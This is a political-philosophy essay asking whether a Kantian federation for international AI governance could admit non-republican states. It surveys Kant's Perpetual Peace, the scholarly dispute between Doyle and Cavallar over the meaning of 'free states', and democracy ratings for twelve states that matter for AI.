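# Whether a Kantian federation for AI governance can include non-republican states

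## Kant's plan for peace and the question it raises for AI

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), titled *Toward Perpetual Peace* in newer translations, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that to end war among themselves for good, states should have republican governments, join a federation, and treat foreigners without hostility. Caranti's *The Kantian Federation* traces the inspiration for both the League of Nations and the United Nations to this essay.

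Kant's readers still argue over whether every member of his proposed federation must be a republic. Anyone building an international body for advanced AI on his principles would therefore have to decide whether a state like present-day China could belong.

### The articles of the treaty

Kant laid the essay out like a peace treaty of his day, with preliminary articles, definitive articles, supplements and an appendix. The timing was pointed. France and Prussia had made peace at Basel that same year, and Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, notes that their treaty contained secret reservations. Kant opens by forbidding exactly that. His six preliminary articles run roughly as follows:

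1. No peace treaty counts if a party secretly keeps back grounds for a future war.
2. No state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.
3. States shall in time abolish their standing armies.
4. No state may run up debts for the sake of its foreign quarrels.
5. No state may interfere by force in another's constitution or government.
6. No state at war may use methods, such as assassins and poisoners, that would make trust impossible afterwards.

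Articles 1, 5 and 6 bind at once. Kant lets rulers delay the other three, provided they keep the purpose in view.

Article 5 is slightly at odds with the rest of the plan. Kant wants every state to become a republic, yet he forbids anyone to impose that change by force. He says that a lawless state can serve as a warning to its neighbours and that its bad example does not injure them. He makes an exception only for a country that has already split into rival states, each claiming the whole.

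Kant thinks that even if every state obeyed all six articles, the result would fall short of peace, because states would still be in a state of nature. People are in a state of nature when they live within reach of each other under no common law or judge. Kant counts this as a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, since nothing prevents fighting from starting. In a footnote, he writes that a person who stays outside the law "does me injury, by mere proximity", so I may make him either come under a law with me or go away. States are in the same condition towards each other, called the "international state of nature". They have no court to settle their quarrels, so they fight, and the stronger side wins whether or not it is right.

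Kant's solution is the three definitive articles. Every state should have a republican constitution. The law between states should rest on "a federation of free states". And foreigners should have a limited right to hospitality: a stranger may ask to deal with the inhabitants, and they may turn him away if doing so would not cause his death, but they may not treat him as an enemy while he behaves peaceably. Kant had in mind European traders, who treated visiting a country as conquering it, and he calls it prudent of China and Japan to have restricted contact with such visitors.

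Kant holds that peace requires all three of these together. He does not say which must come first, as Kleingeld points out, so the list alone does not require a state to wait until its neighbours are republics before it joins them in a federation.

### What Kant means by a republic

For Kant, whether a state is a republic depends on how supreme power is used, not on whether one person, a few, or everybody holds it. A republic can therefore have a king, and a democracy isn't necessarily a republic. A state is republican if it has representative government and the people who make the laws are separate from those who carry them out. It is a despotism if the ruler carries out laws he made himself, because the public will is then just whatever the ruler privately wants.

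The two questions cross to give six kinds of state, which Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), lists, republican monarchy and despotic democracy among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* describes what a republican monarchy might look like: the monarch issues laws in the name of the people's will, and ministers carry them out. Kant himself mentions Frederick the Great, who at least *said* that he was "merely the highest servant of the state". (The emphasis on "said" is Kant's.)

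Kant objects to democracy because everyone both makes the law and applies it. An assembly could pass a law, try a man under it, and rewrite it partway through the trial if the case looked weak. The man would have no fixed law to appeal to. And the "all" who decide against him would not really be all, since he is one of the people and he disagrees.

Fang thinks Kant's criticism of democracy does not condemn today's democracies. On his reading, Kant is attacking the ancient kind, which had no separation of powers, and a democracy that gives executive power to a separate government escapes the criticism. Fang is arguing against Caranti, who thinks the criticism also covers representative democracies because voters and parties pursue their own interests when they legislate. Fang's reading seems safer, since Kant's text objects to one body both making and executing the laws, and partisan voting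 is a different fault. A modern constitutional democracy can therefore be a republic, but this depends on its separated powers and representative system, and holding elections would not be enough.

Kant believes a monarchy can reform itself into a republic more easily than a democracy can. Fang explains that a single ruler can't govern a country alone, so he has to publish rules to direct the people who work for him. Even if the rules are selfish, they give officials something more stable than his mood to act on, and reform can start from there. A democracy of the ancient kind doesn't need to publish rules, because the people can govern directly. Whether or not this is right as history, it means Kant did not think all non-republican states were equally hard to reform.

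### Why citizens should hesitate to start a war

Kant's moral reason for wanting republics is that only a republican constitution fits the idea of a people living under laws they could have agreed to. He also has a practical reason, which is better known.

Kant thinks that if a government needed its citizens' consent to go to war, they would weigh the matter well "before undertaking such a bad business". They would have to fight, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the damage, and carry a debt that burdens them even after peace returns. A ruler who treats the state as his property risks none of this. He keeps his dinners, hunting and palaces, so he can declare war for trifling reasons, as if it were "a kind of pleasure party", and leave his diplomats to justify it.

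Kant's argument that republics will avoid war depends on the consent of the people who would bear its burdens, but his definition of a republic doesn't require that consent. A monarch who legislates in the people's name and has separate ministers execute his laws meets the definition, yet he could still go to war without bearing the burdens himself. Kant seems to have seen this problem. Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he requires citizens to agree, through their representatives, to each particular declaration of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this passage as one of his strongest statements in favour of actual voting.

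Kant's argument has partly held up. Scholars in the 1980s pointed out that democracies had not waged war on each other over the previous two centuries, which brought his essay new readers. But Kleingeld reports that democracies are at least as ready to fight non-democracies as non-democracies are to fight one another. She suggests that citizens of a very powerful state may expect to win and to gain from the war, that their representatives may come from a different class from the soldiers, and that governments can stir up support for war. Caranti therefore treats Kant's argument as one about probabilities.

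So the record supports the claim that democracies keep peace with each other, while Kant had made a broader claim about what republics are like by nature. This is awkward for a mixed federation, because many of its most important dealings would be between a democracy and another kind of state.

### A league without power to compel

States could leave the state of nature in the way that individuals do, by setting up a common authority with the power to make law and enforce it. The result would be a state of states, or world republic, standing over its members roughly as a government stands over citizens. Or they could form a voluntary league, whose members agree to settle disputes peacefully but keep their independence and may leave. (Kant also considers, and rejects, a single power swallowing all the others. He expected "soulless despotism" from that, and then anarchy.)

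In a 1784 essay, Kant called for a federation with coercive powers, similar to the plan of the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French predecessor who wanted a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and an army to enforce their decisions. In 1795 he still thought that reason pointed to a world republic, but states did not want one. He also thought that others had no right to force them into it, since each already had its own legal order. He therefore settled for the league, the "negative substitute", and admitted that war might still break out under it at any time.

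In the second definitive article, "federation" means this league. Kant distinguishes it from a peace treaty, which ends one war, whereas the league aims to end all war. It acquires no power for itself and exists to secure each member's freedom. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he pictures something like a standing congress, to which, as Kleingeld describes it, delegates bring complaints and submit conflicts to mediation or arbitration. The federation would be fragile. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* quotes his remark that it "may be revoked on any occasion", so that its members must renew it from time to time.

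Kant says the federation could begin if a powerful and enlightened people happened to form a republic. Other states could then join it, and the federation would spread from there. Kleingeld takes this as a reference to revolutionary France. Which other states Kant had in mind depends on whether "free states" means republics or merely independent states, and commentators disagree about that.

### From armies to AI

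A federation for AI would be a standing agreement among states to limit the dangers from AI systems that cross borders. States already have some common ground. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), more than 20 nations at the UK AI Safety Summit, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from deliberate misuse of advanced AI and from misalignment, which is when a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. That acknowledgement is not binding. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four models for an international body with a larger role, ranging from a joint research project on safety to an agency that makes and enforces rules. Kant's league could easily host the research project, but an agency able to enforce its rules on an unwilling member would be closer to his state of states.

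Part of Kant's reasoning applies well to AI. A state that develops a dangerous system under no common law threatens its neighbours, meaning anyone the system can reach, even if it intends no harm. His argument from citizens' aversion to war applies poorly, because people notice conscription and war taxes but do not notice, at least until something goes wrong, the risk that a laboratory in their own country takes on their behalf. Meanwhile, they may like its products. If republics are better members of an AI federation, there must be other reasons as well.

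Leaving governments out does not avoid the question of membership either. Companies and other bodies take part in international AI governance, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that states still control the agenda, the agreements and their implementation, and that only a few states take part continuously in the main efforts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the United States focus on domestic governance and argues that private governance organisations are likely to work across borders more easily than governments can. But it also acknowledges that any international scheme must deal with the tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty.

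A regime made up only of republics has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because its members can claim to act for people who have some say in what their governments do. It also comes closest to the world Kant describes in his first definitive article. But it leaves out China, a one-party state and one of the two leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Even if the republics agreed on an excellent set of limits, Chinese laboratories would have no obligation to keep them, and laboratories in the republics could use this as an argument for loosening the limits.

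A universal regime covers the danger from AI wherever it arises, if its members keep their word. But it also lets authoritarian governments help make the rules. Those rules would apply to people in the republics as well as to the authoritarian governments' own subjects, most of whom had no part in choosing who speaks for them.

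## Does "free states" mean republics? The dispute over Kant's text

Kant used "free states" in the title of his second definitive article, but he never said what makes a state free. On the exclusive reading, free states are republics, so only republics may join the federation. On the inclusive reading, a free state is one that no other state rules, so a despotism may join too.

The first definitive article requires every state to become a republic. Once they all have, the federation has the same members on both readings, so the readings disagree only about who may join before then. Kant expected the transition to perpetual peace to be long. Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) cites a lecture in which Kant allowed thousands of years for reaching a world federation. Any federation that states set up for AI this century would fall within that transition, so it matters whether Kant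 would have admitted non-republican states during it.

### A separate peace among republics

The exclusive reading owes much of its following to the American political scientist Michael Doyle. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies and Foreign Affairs* (1983), he argued that Kant could explain why liberal states keep peace only with one another. He thought the usual explanations all failed. States of the same type don't generally get along, since feudal lords fought each other constantly and communist states had recently gone to war in East Asia. A dominant power couldn't have kept the liberal states in order either, because their peace held between the world wars, when no such power existed.

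On his account, republics make peace among themselves in a "pacific union", which grows as new republics appear. He calls this an "ever expanding separate peace". Republics continue to have wars with non-liberal states until no such states remain, and the peace then includes every state.

Doyle acknowledges how much of this is interpretation. Kant writes of a league that endures and spreads, and Doyle adds the words "of liberal republics". He introduces his account in a footnote with "I think Kant meant". He keeps to this reading in *Liberal internationalism*, a later essay on the Nobel Prize's website, where he again writes that liberal states have created a separate peace, "as Kant argued they would".

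Georg Cavallar, an Austrian Kant scholar, disagrees with nearly all of this. In *Kantian perspectives on democratic peace* (2001), he objects that Kant's explanation of why republics avoid war can't account for a separate peace, in which republics avoid war only with each other. The burdens of war that make Kant's citizens hesitate don't depend on how the enemy governs itself, so they should be as reluctant to fight a despot as to fight another republic. To explain the difference, Doyle adds the respect that liberal states have for one another as protectors of rights, but Cavallar thinks this is Doyle's theory and not Kant's. He seems right that the citizens' reluctance can't explain a separate peace. This weakens Doyle's case but doesn't show that Kant wanted despots in the federation.

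Doyle's union also couldn't have an admissions policy. He says that nobody ever institutionalised a specifically liberal union, and that liberal states have behaved "as if" they had signed Kant's treaty. In effect, a state belongs to the union if the liberal states treat it as one of their own. That is hard to turn into a rule for an organisation with a charter and seats, where somebody has to decide which states to admit.

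There is also a moral argument for the exclusive reading. If only human beings ultimately matter, a state deserves respect only so far as it protects its people's rights, and a despotism has no standing to claim membership. Cavallar calls this view normative individualism. He thinks Doyle assumes it and that the legal philosopher Fernando Tesón shares it. Kleingeld cites Tesón for a critique of Kant's opposition to intervention. Kant's ban on intervention protects despotic states as well as republics, so anyone who thinks despotic states have no standing will want to revise it. But that would be a correction of Kant, not evidence of what he meant by "free states".

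### The powerful republic and its neighbours

Doyle's best evidence is the passage on how the federation could start. Kant writes that if fortune provides a powerful republic, that republic will give the federation "a fulcrum" ("focal point" in the translation Cavallar uses). Other states can then attach themselves to the republic and so secure their freedom under international law.

Kant remarks in passing that a republic "by its nature must be inclined to perpetual peace". Those who read "free states" as republics only can argue that he mentions this because the inclination to peace is what makes a state fit to be a member. The league cannot compel anyone, so it depends entirely on its members' goodwill, and a despot who can go to war for trifling reasons looks like a poor candidate.

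But the remark has another explanation. The state that starts a league has to commit before any other does, and a state naturally inclined towards peace is more likely to take that step. States that join later are entering an existing league, and may do so for selfish reasons. Kleingeld takes Kant to expect that war will become so costly and destructive that states will enter a voluntary league out of self-interest, if they have no nobler motive.

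What Kant is trying to prove also counts slightly against Doyle. He wants to show that the federation is practicable, and he relies on one stroke of luck. If every other member had to become a republic before it joined, he would need the luck to repeat itself all over the world. (Elsewhere he does argue that the burdens of war push despotic states towards reform, so an exclusive reader can say that luck isn't needed. But Kant doesn't bring that argument in here.)

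The history doesn't settle whether "free states" means republics either. If Kant was thinking of revolutionary France, as Kleingeld believes, he had two models to draw on. French officials spoke of liberating other peoples from their tyrants and allying with the resulting states. Kleingeld suggests that Kant may have had in mind places like the Dutch Republic, where the French were at first welcome in early 1795. A federation on that model would be a group of republics. But in the same year France also made peace with Prussia and Spain, which were monarchies and remained so.

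Kant makes the first member a republic but leaves open what the "other states" must be like when they join. Cavallar concedes that Kant makes no explicit statement about this anywhere.

### How Kant uses the word "free"

Cavallar, following the international relations scholar John MacMillan, argues that Kant chose his terms carefully and would have written "republican states" if he had meant that, since he had used the word "republican" only a few pages earlier. Cavallar adds that "free" can't be a synonym for "republican", because freedom is only one of the three principles on which Kant rests a republic: the freedom of its members, their equality, and their relation to a common legislation.

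The point about the three principles is weaker than it looks. The principles concern the people inside a state, whereas "free states" describes the states themselves. A writer could easily call a state free as shorthand for one whose people are free, even if a full definition of a republic would mention more than freedom.

Kant's other remarks about the freedom of states in the same essay are better evidence. When he discusses states that others have acquired by inheritance or purchase, he speaks of restoring "the freedom of states which have been deprived of it". Those states had lost their independence. In the second definitive article, he says that the league exists to secure "the freedom of the state itself and of other states in league with it", without requiring them to submit to laws that others can enforce. In both passages, a state is free if no outside power gives it orders. It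 would be odd for the word to mean something else in the title of the second article.

Kant's definition of individual freedom fits with this. A person is free, in the legal sense, if he has to obey only those external laws to which he could have consented. Cavallar applies the same idea to states, so that a "free" state means a sovereign one.

Kleingeld finds the phrase "free states" ambiguous when read alone. It could mean states under no binding international law, or states with a lawful freedom in relation to each other, like the freedom citizens have within a republic. Neither sense limits the phrase to republics, as the exclusive reading does, because a monarchy could be free in either way.

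This more or less settles what the title means, but not who may join, because Kant could have had other grounds for excluding despotisms.

### Interference, and the duty to join

Kant's ban on forcible interference is the fifth preliminary article. Caranti describes the preliminary articles as guidelines for rulers in the period before the definitive articles take full effect, which is the period the two readings disagree about. Cavallar takes the ban to show that Kant gives despotic and republican states the same rights during that period. He argues that one violation of rights doesn't justify another, and that a state that claims a right to intervene while denying it to others has abandoned the equality on which international law depends.

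That seems correct, but a ban on force doesn't give any state a right to join. Republics could fully obey the fifth article while admitting only each other. The article would forbid them to invade a despotic state, impose a new constitution and then admit it.

Kleingeld explains why Kant would object to this even if the despot were brutal, and she starts from the freedom of individuals, as normative individualism does. The people may well want to be rid of their despot, but it doesn't follow that they want to live under this federation and its idea of justice. She compares imposing the federation on them to a law that rescues someone from an abusive marriage by marrying the victim to a better person without asking. Caring about individuals more than states therefore doesn't automatically lead to the exclusive reading, and it can be a reason to let a badly governed state decide for itself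 whether to join.

Kant's account of the league's purpose gives the inclusive reading more support. In the Doctrine of Right, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with law, he says that members protect each other against outside attack and stay out of each other's internal disagreements. MacMillan, whom Cavallar quotes, sums this up as a league that "penalises aggression, not regime". A conduct test for membership, which looks at how a state behaves towards other states, would therefore fit the league's purpose, whereas a regime test would look at how a state governs itself at home, which is not the league's business.

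Someone who reads Kant as excluding non-republics could answer, correctly, that he believed a state's form of government predicts its conduct. But he concluded from this that every state ought to become a republic, not that the league should turn away a state that hadn't yet become one.

Excluding non-republics is also hard to reconcile with the start of the second definitive article, where Kant says that each state "may and should", for its own security, demand that the others enter into a lawful arrangement with it. He bases this demand on proximity alone and doesn't restrict it to republics. In his view, non-republics are the greater danger. It would be strange to demand that a neighbour come under a common law and then exclude it because of its constitution.

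Kleingeld adds that Kant thinks states have a duty to join a league that promotes peace, though nobody may force them to. If despotic states have this duty, an exclusive federation would prevent them from fulfilling it. A defender of the exclusive reading could reply that their duty is to reform first and join afterwards. Yet Kant calls peace "a direct duty" and expects reform to be gradual, so requiring states to finish reforming before they join would make them put off an urgent duty.

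### Courts and republics at The Hague

In the Doctrine of Right, Kant gives a historical example of the congress he has in mind. After the War of the Spanish Succession, he writes, ministers from most European courts and "even of the smallest republics" brought their complaints about aggression to the assembly of the States General at The Hague. He sees nothing odd in monarchies and republics using the same assembly. He also says that neighbouring states are free to join such a congress and, as Cavallar points out, doesn't limit this to some of them.

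This is the most direct evidence, because Kant is talking about actual participants, but it isn't quite as direct as Cavallar suggests. For Kant, a state with a king can be a republic, so the presence of royal courts doesn't by itself prove that despotisms took part. The small states called republics may also not have been republics by his definition.

Still, it's hard to believe that Kant thought "most European courts" of that time would have passed his test, so they would be a very poor example of members of a league with a regime test. He credits even Frederick the Great only with saying the right thing. In *Perpetual Peace* he says European sovereigns take pride in the thousands of people they can order to sacrifice themselves "for something that does not concern them".

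A state could bring a complaint to an assembly without being a member, but bringing complaints and having them arbitrated is most of what members do in Kant's congress. The passage dates from 1797, two years after *Perpetual Peace*. The gap would matter more if Kant had changed his mind about the institution in between, but both the league in *Perpetual Peace* and the later congress are voluntary, and neither can compel its members.

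The example also suggests how to fit the passage about the powerful republic into the inclusive reading. The States General was the governing assembly of the Dutch Republic, so courts of every kind gathered around a republic. Kant doesn't make this connection himself, so it is only weak evidence for the inclusive reading, but the example does show that a republican centre and non-republican members are compatible in a case he approved of.

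### Whether reform can come before peace

Cavallar relies heavily on Kant's 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Purpose*. In its seventh proposition, Kant says that the problem of a perfect civil constitution can't be solved unless the problem of lawful relations between states is solved too. If that is right, a federation that admits despotic states only after they reform requires something they can't do until they join. Cavallar concludes that restricting membership would defeat its own purpose.

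Cavallar finds support in a footnote in *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), where Kant remarks that a people with extensive territory in Europe may feel that only a monarchy can preserve it among powerful neighbours. Prussia was in this position, with exposed lands and France, Austria and Russia to worry about. Cavallar argues that, for Kant, a state has a strict duty to preserve itself and only a looser duty to improve its constitution, so it may put off reform while its neighbours threaten it. A federation that excluded non-republican states would leave that threat in place, so they could still use it to justify delaying reform. Iring Fetscher thinks Kant may have written the footnote to calm the censor, and Cavallar says he doesn't want to overemphasise it.

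The seventh proposition supports his argument less than he suggests, because Kleingeld reports that Kant reversed the order in later essays and said international peace would come only after states had become republics. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant made each depend on the other. The federation of 1784 also had coercive powers, so it could have promised Prussia real protection, whereas the league of 1795 can offer a place to negotiate and the hope that other members will help.

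*Perpetual Peace* also poses a difficulty, because Kant imagines a powerful people forming a republic before any federation exists. He therefore can't have thought that reform always has to wait for peace. The seventh proposition is about a *perfect* constitution, and perhaps an imperfect republic can manage without lawful neighbours.

A more modest claim remains, which Kleingeld finds in Kant's writings on history from the first onwards. War and the threat of war use up money and attention that could have gone into education and better government, so states improve more easily when there is less war. This would be a good reason to want despotic states in the league, if membership makes them safer and safety leads them to reform. It doesn't show that Kant thought the league had to accept them.

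### A league that leaves some states outside

If republics make peace only with each other, the state of nature continues between them and everyone else. Cavallar quotes Andrew Hurrell, a scholar of international relations, who argues that a federation which can't become universal serves "merely to rearrange the units within the international anarchy". Daniele Archibugi thinks two opposed super-federations would make any conflict more dangerous, and he cites the Cold War. Hegel had already criticized federations of states on the grounds that a federation "must generate opposition and create an enemy". Cavallar suggests that Hegel was thinking of limited federations like the Holy Alliance of 1815, in which case his criticism applies only to federations that exclude some states.

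Kant made a similar point about a state of states in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. As Kleingeld explains, he worried that a single one might become too large to protect all its members. Having several wouldn't solve the problem, because they would be in a state of nature with one another. The same reasoning applies to a league of republics that faces a league of despotisms.

Every voluntary league is partial when it starts. Kant says that his federation "should gradually spread to all states", so it will have outsiders for a while whichever reading is correct. Hurrell objects to a federation that can't become universal, but Doyle can reply that his union is supposed to become universal too, only later.

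Under the inclusive reading, a despotic state can join the federation by agreeing to its terms. Under the exclusive reading, it must first change its constitution, which its rulers may regard as a demand that they give up power. They would then have some reason to see the federation as an alliance against them, even if its members meant them no harm. An exclusive federation would therefore be worse at its purpose, which is to get states out of the international state of nature. But because this argument is about consequences, it is better evidence for what Kant should have said than for what he did say.

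### Exclusion for conduct

The inclusive reading is compatible with removing a state from the federation for its conduct. In section 60 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant describes an "unjust enemy" as a state whose words or deeds publicly reveal a principle that would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example is breaking public treaties. Since this threatens everyone's freedom, other states may unite to take away the offender's power to do it again. They may not divide up its territory, because its people keep their right to form a state.

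Kant's test here is about conduct, so a republic that openly broke its treaties could be an unjust enemy, while a despotism that kept them would not be. In a federation for AI, the closest equivalent to an unjust enemy would be a state that signs limits on dangerous systems and then openly ignores them, whatever its constitution. Kant doesn't discuss expulsion from the league in this section, so exclusion is an inference, but it seems a safe one, since states can hardly combine against an offender and still treat it as a member in good standing.

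The same section also gives exclusive readers some support. Kant allows the victors to make the defeated people adopt a new constitution that is less favourable to war. So he thinks the constitution is part of the trouble, and he permits an interference that the fifth preliminary article seems to rule out. However, he permits it only after the state has behaved in a way that makes peace impossible, not merely because its constitution is bad.

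A more serious problem is who decides whether a state is an unjust enemy. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that neither side in a war can count as unjust, because there is no court to judge between them. Two years later, in section 60 of the Doctrine of Right, he says that a state can be an unjust enemy, but there is still no court with authority over it. As long as each state judges its own case, a government that wants to exclude a rival can easily find a treaty violation to cite. The two texts may also conflict. Caranti reports that two other commentators, Byrd and Hruschka, think the Doctrine of Right takes the opposite position from *Perpetual Peace* on whether states have a right to wage war. Anyone who uses section 60 to fill in the membership rules of the 1795 federation may therefore be combining incompatible texts.

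Cavallar would make one exception based on regime, for governments that deny that part of their population are persons with rights at all. His examples are Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. He argues that such a government is in a state of nature with that part of its population, so the state has destroyed itself as a legal person and other states owe it nothing, though they still have duties to its people. Denying people only certain rights is also bad, but it leaves a legal order standing.

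Cavallar admits that this exception "certainly goes beyond Kant's texts", though he thinks it applies Kant's principles. Kant opposes coercing states because they already have an internal legal order, and that reason no longer holds if a regime has destroyed its legal order. But the exception reintroduces a test of a state's regime, even if only a few governments would fail it. It also fits poorly with Cavallar's own comparison of Kant's federation to the Charter of the United Nations, which admits all peace-loving states. Stalin's Soviet Union, which his exception would have excluded, was a founding member of the United Nations.

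### How strongly the text supports each reading

In 2022, Caranti still listed the membership question among the parts of Kant's theory that need clarification. The question may have lasted partly because of a tension in Kant's own thought. Antonio Franceschet credits Hurrell with describing Kant's "uneasy commitment to both statism and cosmopolitanism", meaning the rights of states and a community of all human beings. Readers who start from the rights of states will find it natural to admit them all, while those who start from individual rights will be more inclined to ask how each state treats its people.

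No sentence in Kant settles the matter, but the exclusive reading has weak support as a claim about who may enter. It requires "other states" to mean "other republics" in a passage where Kant could easily have written that, and it requires him to have forgotten the condition when he described the congress at The Hague. The reading has much stronger support as a claim about how the process begins and ends, since Kant thinks that a republic is the most likely founder and that peace will remain unfinished until every state is a republic.

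The inclusive reading has fairly strong support if it means that the federation *may* admit a non-republican state that accepts its terms, but weaker support if it means that the federation *must* do so. Kant says that neighbouring states are free to join, and his argument about the dangers of living side by side would be hard to carry through if some neighbours were excluded. But he never describes a procedure for admission or says why it would be wrong for republics to also form a closer association of their own.

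## Which states would pass a republican test

Even if Kant would have admitted despotisms, the governments that set up a federation for AI could decide to admit only republics. Someone would then have to write a test for whether a state is a republic and apply it to particular countries. Kant gives less help with this than his short definition of a republic suggests.

### Kings who govern like republicans

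Kant allows that a monarch can govern in "the spirit of a representative system" even if no representatives limit him. Such a king makes the laws himself, but only laws that his people could have agreed to. Kant's example is Frederick the Great. Cavallar thinks that much of Frederick's rule fit this spirit, and that Kant saw Prussia as neither a republic nor a despotism.

In his notes, Kant compares the perfect republic to the "invisible church", the ideal that actual churches only approximate. No existing state is fully a republic in this sense, and states can only approach the ideal through gradual reform. Cavallar therefore places states on a scale from the ideal republic to totalitarian states. A monarchy may be moving toward the ideal while a country that calls itself a republic is moving away from it.

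This fits what Kant says about reform, but *Perpetual Peace* divides governments into republican and despotic, with nothing in between. Cavallar therefore has to treat the two words as abstractions that real states match only to some degree. If he is right, a regime test needs a cut-off, and Kant doesn't supply one. Cavallar would set it low enough to admit both liberal societies and what the American philosopher John Rawls calls "hierarchical" societies, which are lawful and peaceful but not liberal. Rawls distinguishes both kinds from outlaw states.

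Judging a state by its ruler's spirit also has a practical problem, because the judgment may not hold under the next ruler. After Frederick died in 1786, his successor tightened censorship, and in 1794 the new king's government reprimanded Kant himself for his writings on religion. A federation that had admitted Prussia because of Frederick would then have had a member that governed rather differently, although Prussia was still the same kind of monarchy.

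Scholars who apply Kant's standard to real countries get very different results. Cavallar reports that the German political scientist Ernst-Otto Czempiel thinks no nineteenth-century democracy met it and that today's Western democracies are "collective monarchies", because the people who would bear the burdens of a war don't get to vote on it. His test would leave a federation with almost no members. Doyle is much less strict. He accepts states in which only 30 per cent of men could vote, and his list of liberal states starts with the France of 1790 to 1795, a period that includes the Terror.

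### Twelve states that matter for AI

The United States and China lead in frontier AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they use, and the Netherlands and Japan supply equipment that chip factories can't easily replace. The United Kingdom, France, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have important laboratories, chip designers or data centres.

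One could apply Kant's separation of powers strictly and say that the head of the government may not sit in the legislature. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, France and the Netherlands would pass. The United Kingdom, Japan, India, Israel and Singapore would fail, because each has a prime minister who sits in parliament and usually controls its majority. That seems a silly reason to exclude Japan. (Kant did have a low opinion of Britain, but for another reason. In *The Contest of Faculties*, he argued that a king who can start wars without asking the people is an absolute monarch, whatever the constitution may say.)

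Under a looser version of the test, a state passes if its elected legislature can reject the government's bills and independent courts apply the laws. All five parliamentary states pass on paper, though the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its parliament has had little occasion to reject a bill.

China has a legislature, the National People's Congress, and a separate executive, the State Council. But the Communist Party directs both, so the separation is only formal. In the United Arab Emirates, the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates jointly hold the highest authority over both law and policy, and the partly elected national council only advises, an arrangement close to Kant's definition of despotism.

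Democracy indices rely on ratings of how a country works in practice. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use data from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. They sort countries into four types:

- Liberal democracies have free and fair elections, and their courts and legislatures constrain the government.
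- Electoral democracies have the elections but fall short on the constraints.
- Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections, but without enough freedom or fairness.
- Closed autocracies don't hold multiparty elections for the executive.

They also publish a "liberal component" from 0 to 1, which covers checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. This is closer to Kant's concern than any measure of elections. Freedom House, a research group in Washington, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) and rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Both sets of ratings describe 2025. In the table, a plus means the country might belong in the type above, and a minus means it might belong in the type below.

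| State | Kant's separation of powers | Type in Nord and colleagues | Liberal component | Freedom House rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strict | Electoral democracy (+) | 0.75 | Free |
| China | On paper only | Closed autocracy | 0.14 | Not Free |
| Taiwan | Strict | Liberal democracy | 0.89 | Free |
| South Korea | Strict | Liberal democracy | 0.91 | Free |
| Japan | Loose | Liberal democracy | 0.90 | Free |
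| Netherlands | Strict | Liberal democracy | 0.94 | Free |
| United Kingdom | Loose | Electoral democracy (+) | 0.90 | Free |
| France | Strict | Liberal democracy (−) | 0.94 | Free |
| India | Loose | Electoral autocracy | 0.58 | Partly Free |
| Israel | Loose | Electoral democracy (+) | 0.85 | Free |
| Singapore | Loose | Electoral autocracy | 0.77 | Partly Free |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Closed autocracy | 0.26 | Not Free |

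China and the United Arab Emirates fail every version of the test. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and France pass on both indices, though there is some doubt about France. Whether the other five states pass depends on the cut-off. A federation of liberal democracies would exclude the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, leaving five of the twelve states as members. A federation open to any democracy would admit those three, for a total of eight. One that accepted states rated Partly Free, or used the loose version of Kant's test, would also admit India and Singapore, for a total of ten.

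A regime test gives a clear result for China, the case most people have in mind, but the result is unclear for nearly half the states on the list.

Some of the results would be hard to defend in a treaty. Singapore scores slightly higher than the United States on the liberal component, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Jordan, a kingdom that Nord and colleagues class as a closed autocracy, also scores higher than the United States, at 0.76. Kant might have been less surprised by this than a modern reader. The four types also don't correspond to ranges of an overall score. Italy counts as a liberal democracy with 0.64 on the report's main index of liberal democracy, while the United Kingdom, with 0.69, does not.

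Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. They also note that V-Dem's steering committee has not officially endorsed the four-way classification. The ratings are still useful for research, where a few misclassified countries will not change the overall picture, but if a federation used them to decide membership, it would wrongly admit or turn away a government with each misclassification.

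### The United States changes category

According to Nord and colleagues, the United States stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years. Its score on the main index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest annual drop in the country's history. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall, and all six had coups, including one in which a president seized extra powers. The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third and is now at its lowest in over a century. The scores for elections hardly changed.

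Freedom House sees the same trend but a much smaller change. It lowered the American score by 3 points to 81, the lowest since it began using the 100-point scale in 2002, but still rates the country Free. It blames the decline on gridlock in Congress, presidents acting on their own authority, reprisals for nonviolent speech, and weaker safeguards against corruption. China scores 9, and Taipei Times (2026) reports scores of 93 for Taiwan and 96 for Japan.

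The American decline matters more under Kant's test than under a test of elections. Kant cared about whether those who execute the laws also make them, and both organisations find much of the trouble in the relation between the president and Congress. A president who rules by decree while the legislature stands aside is moving towards what Kant called despotism, even if he was fairly elected. The United States is still a long way from that. Congress continues to legislate, and Nord and colleagues mention four federal judges who ruled against the president's orders targeting law firms.

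Suppose a federation open only to liberal democracies had started work in 2024, with the United States as a founder. By spring 2026 it would have had to consider suspending the United States, the world leader in frontier AI, and the other members would almost certainly have found a reason not to. They could avoid this embarrassment by testing states only when they apply, but then the federation would gradually fill with members that no longer meet its standard.

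### Three entry rules in practice

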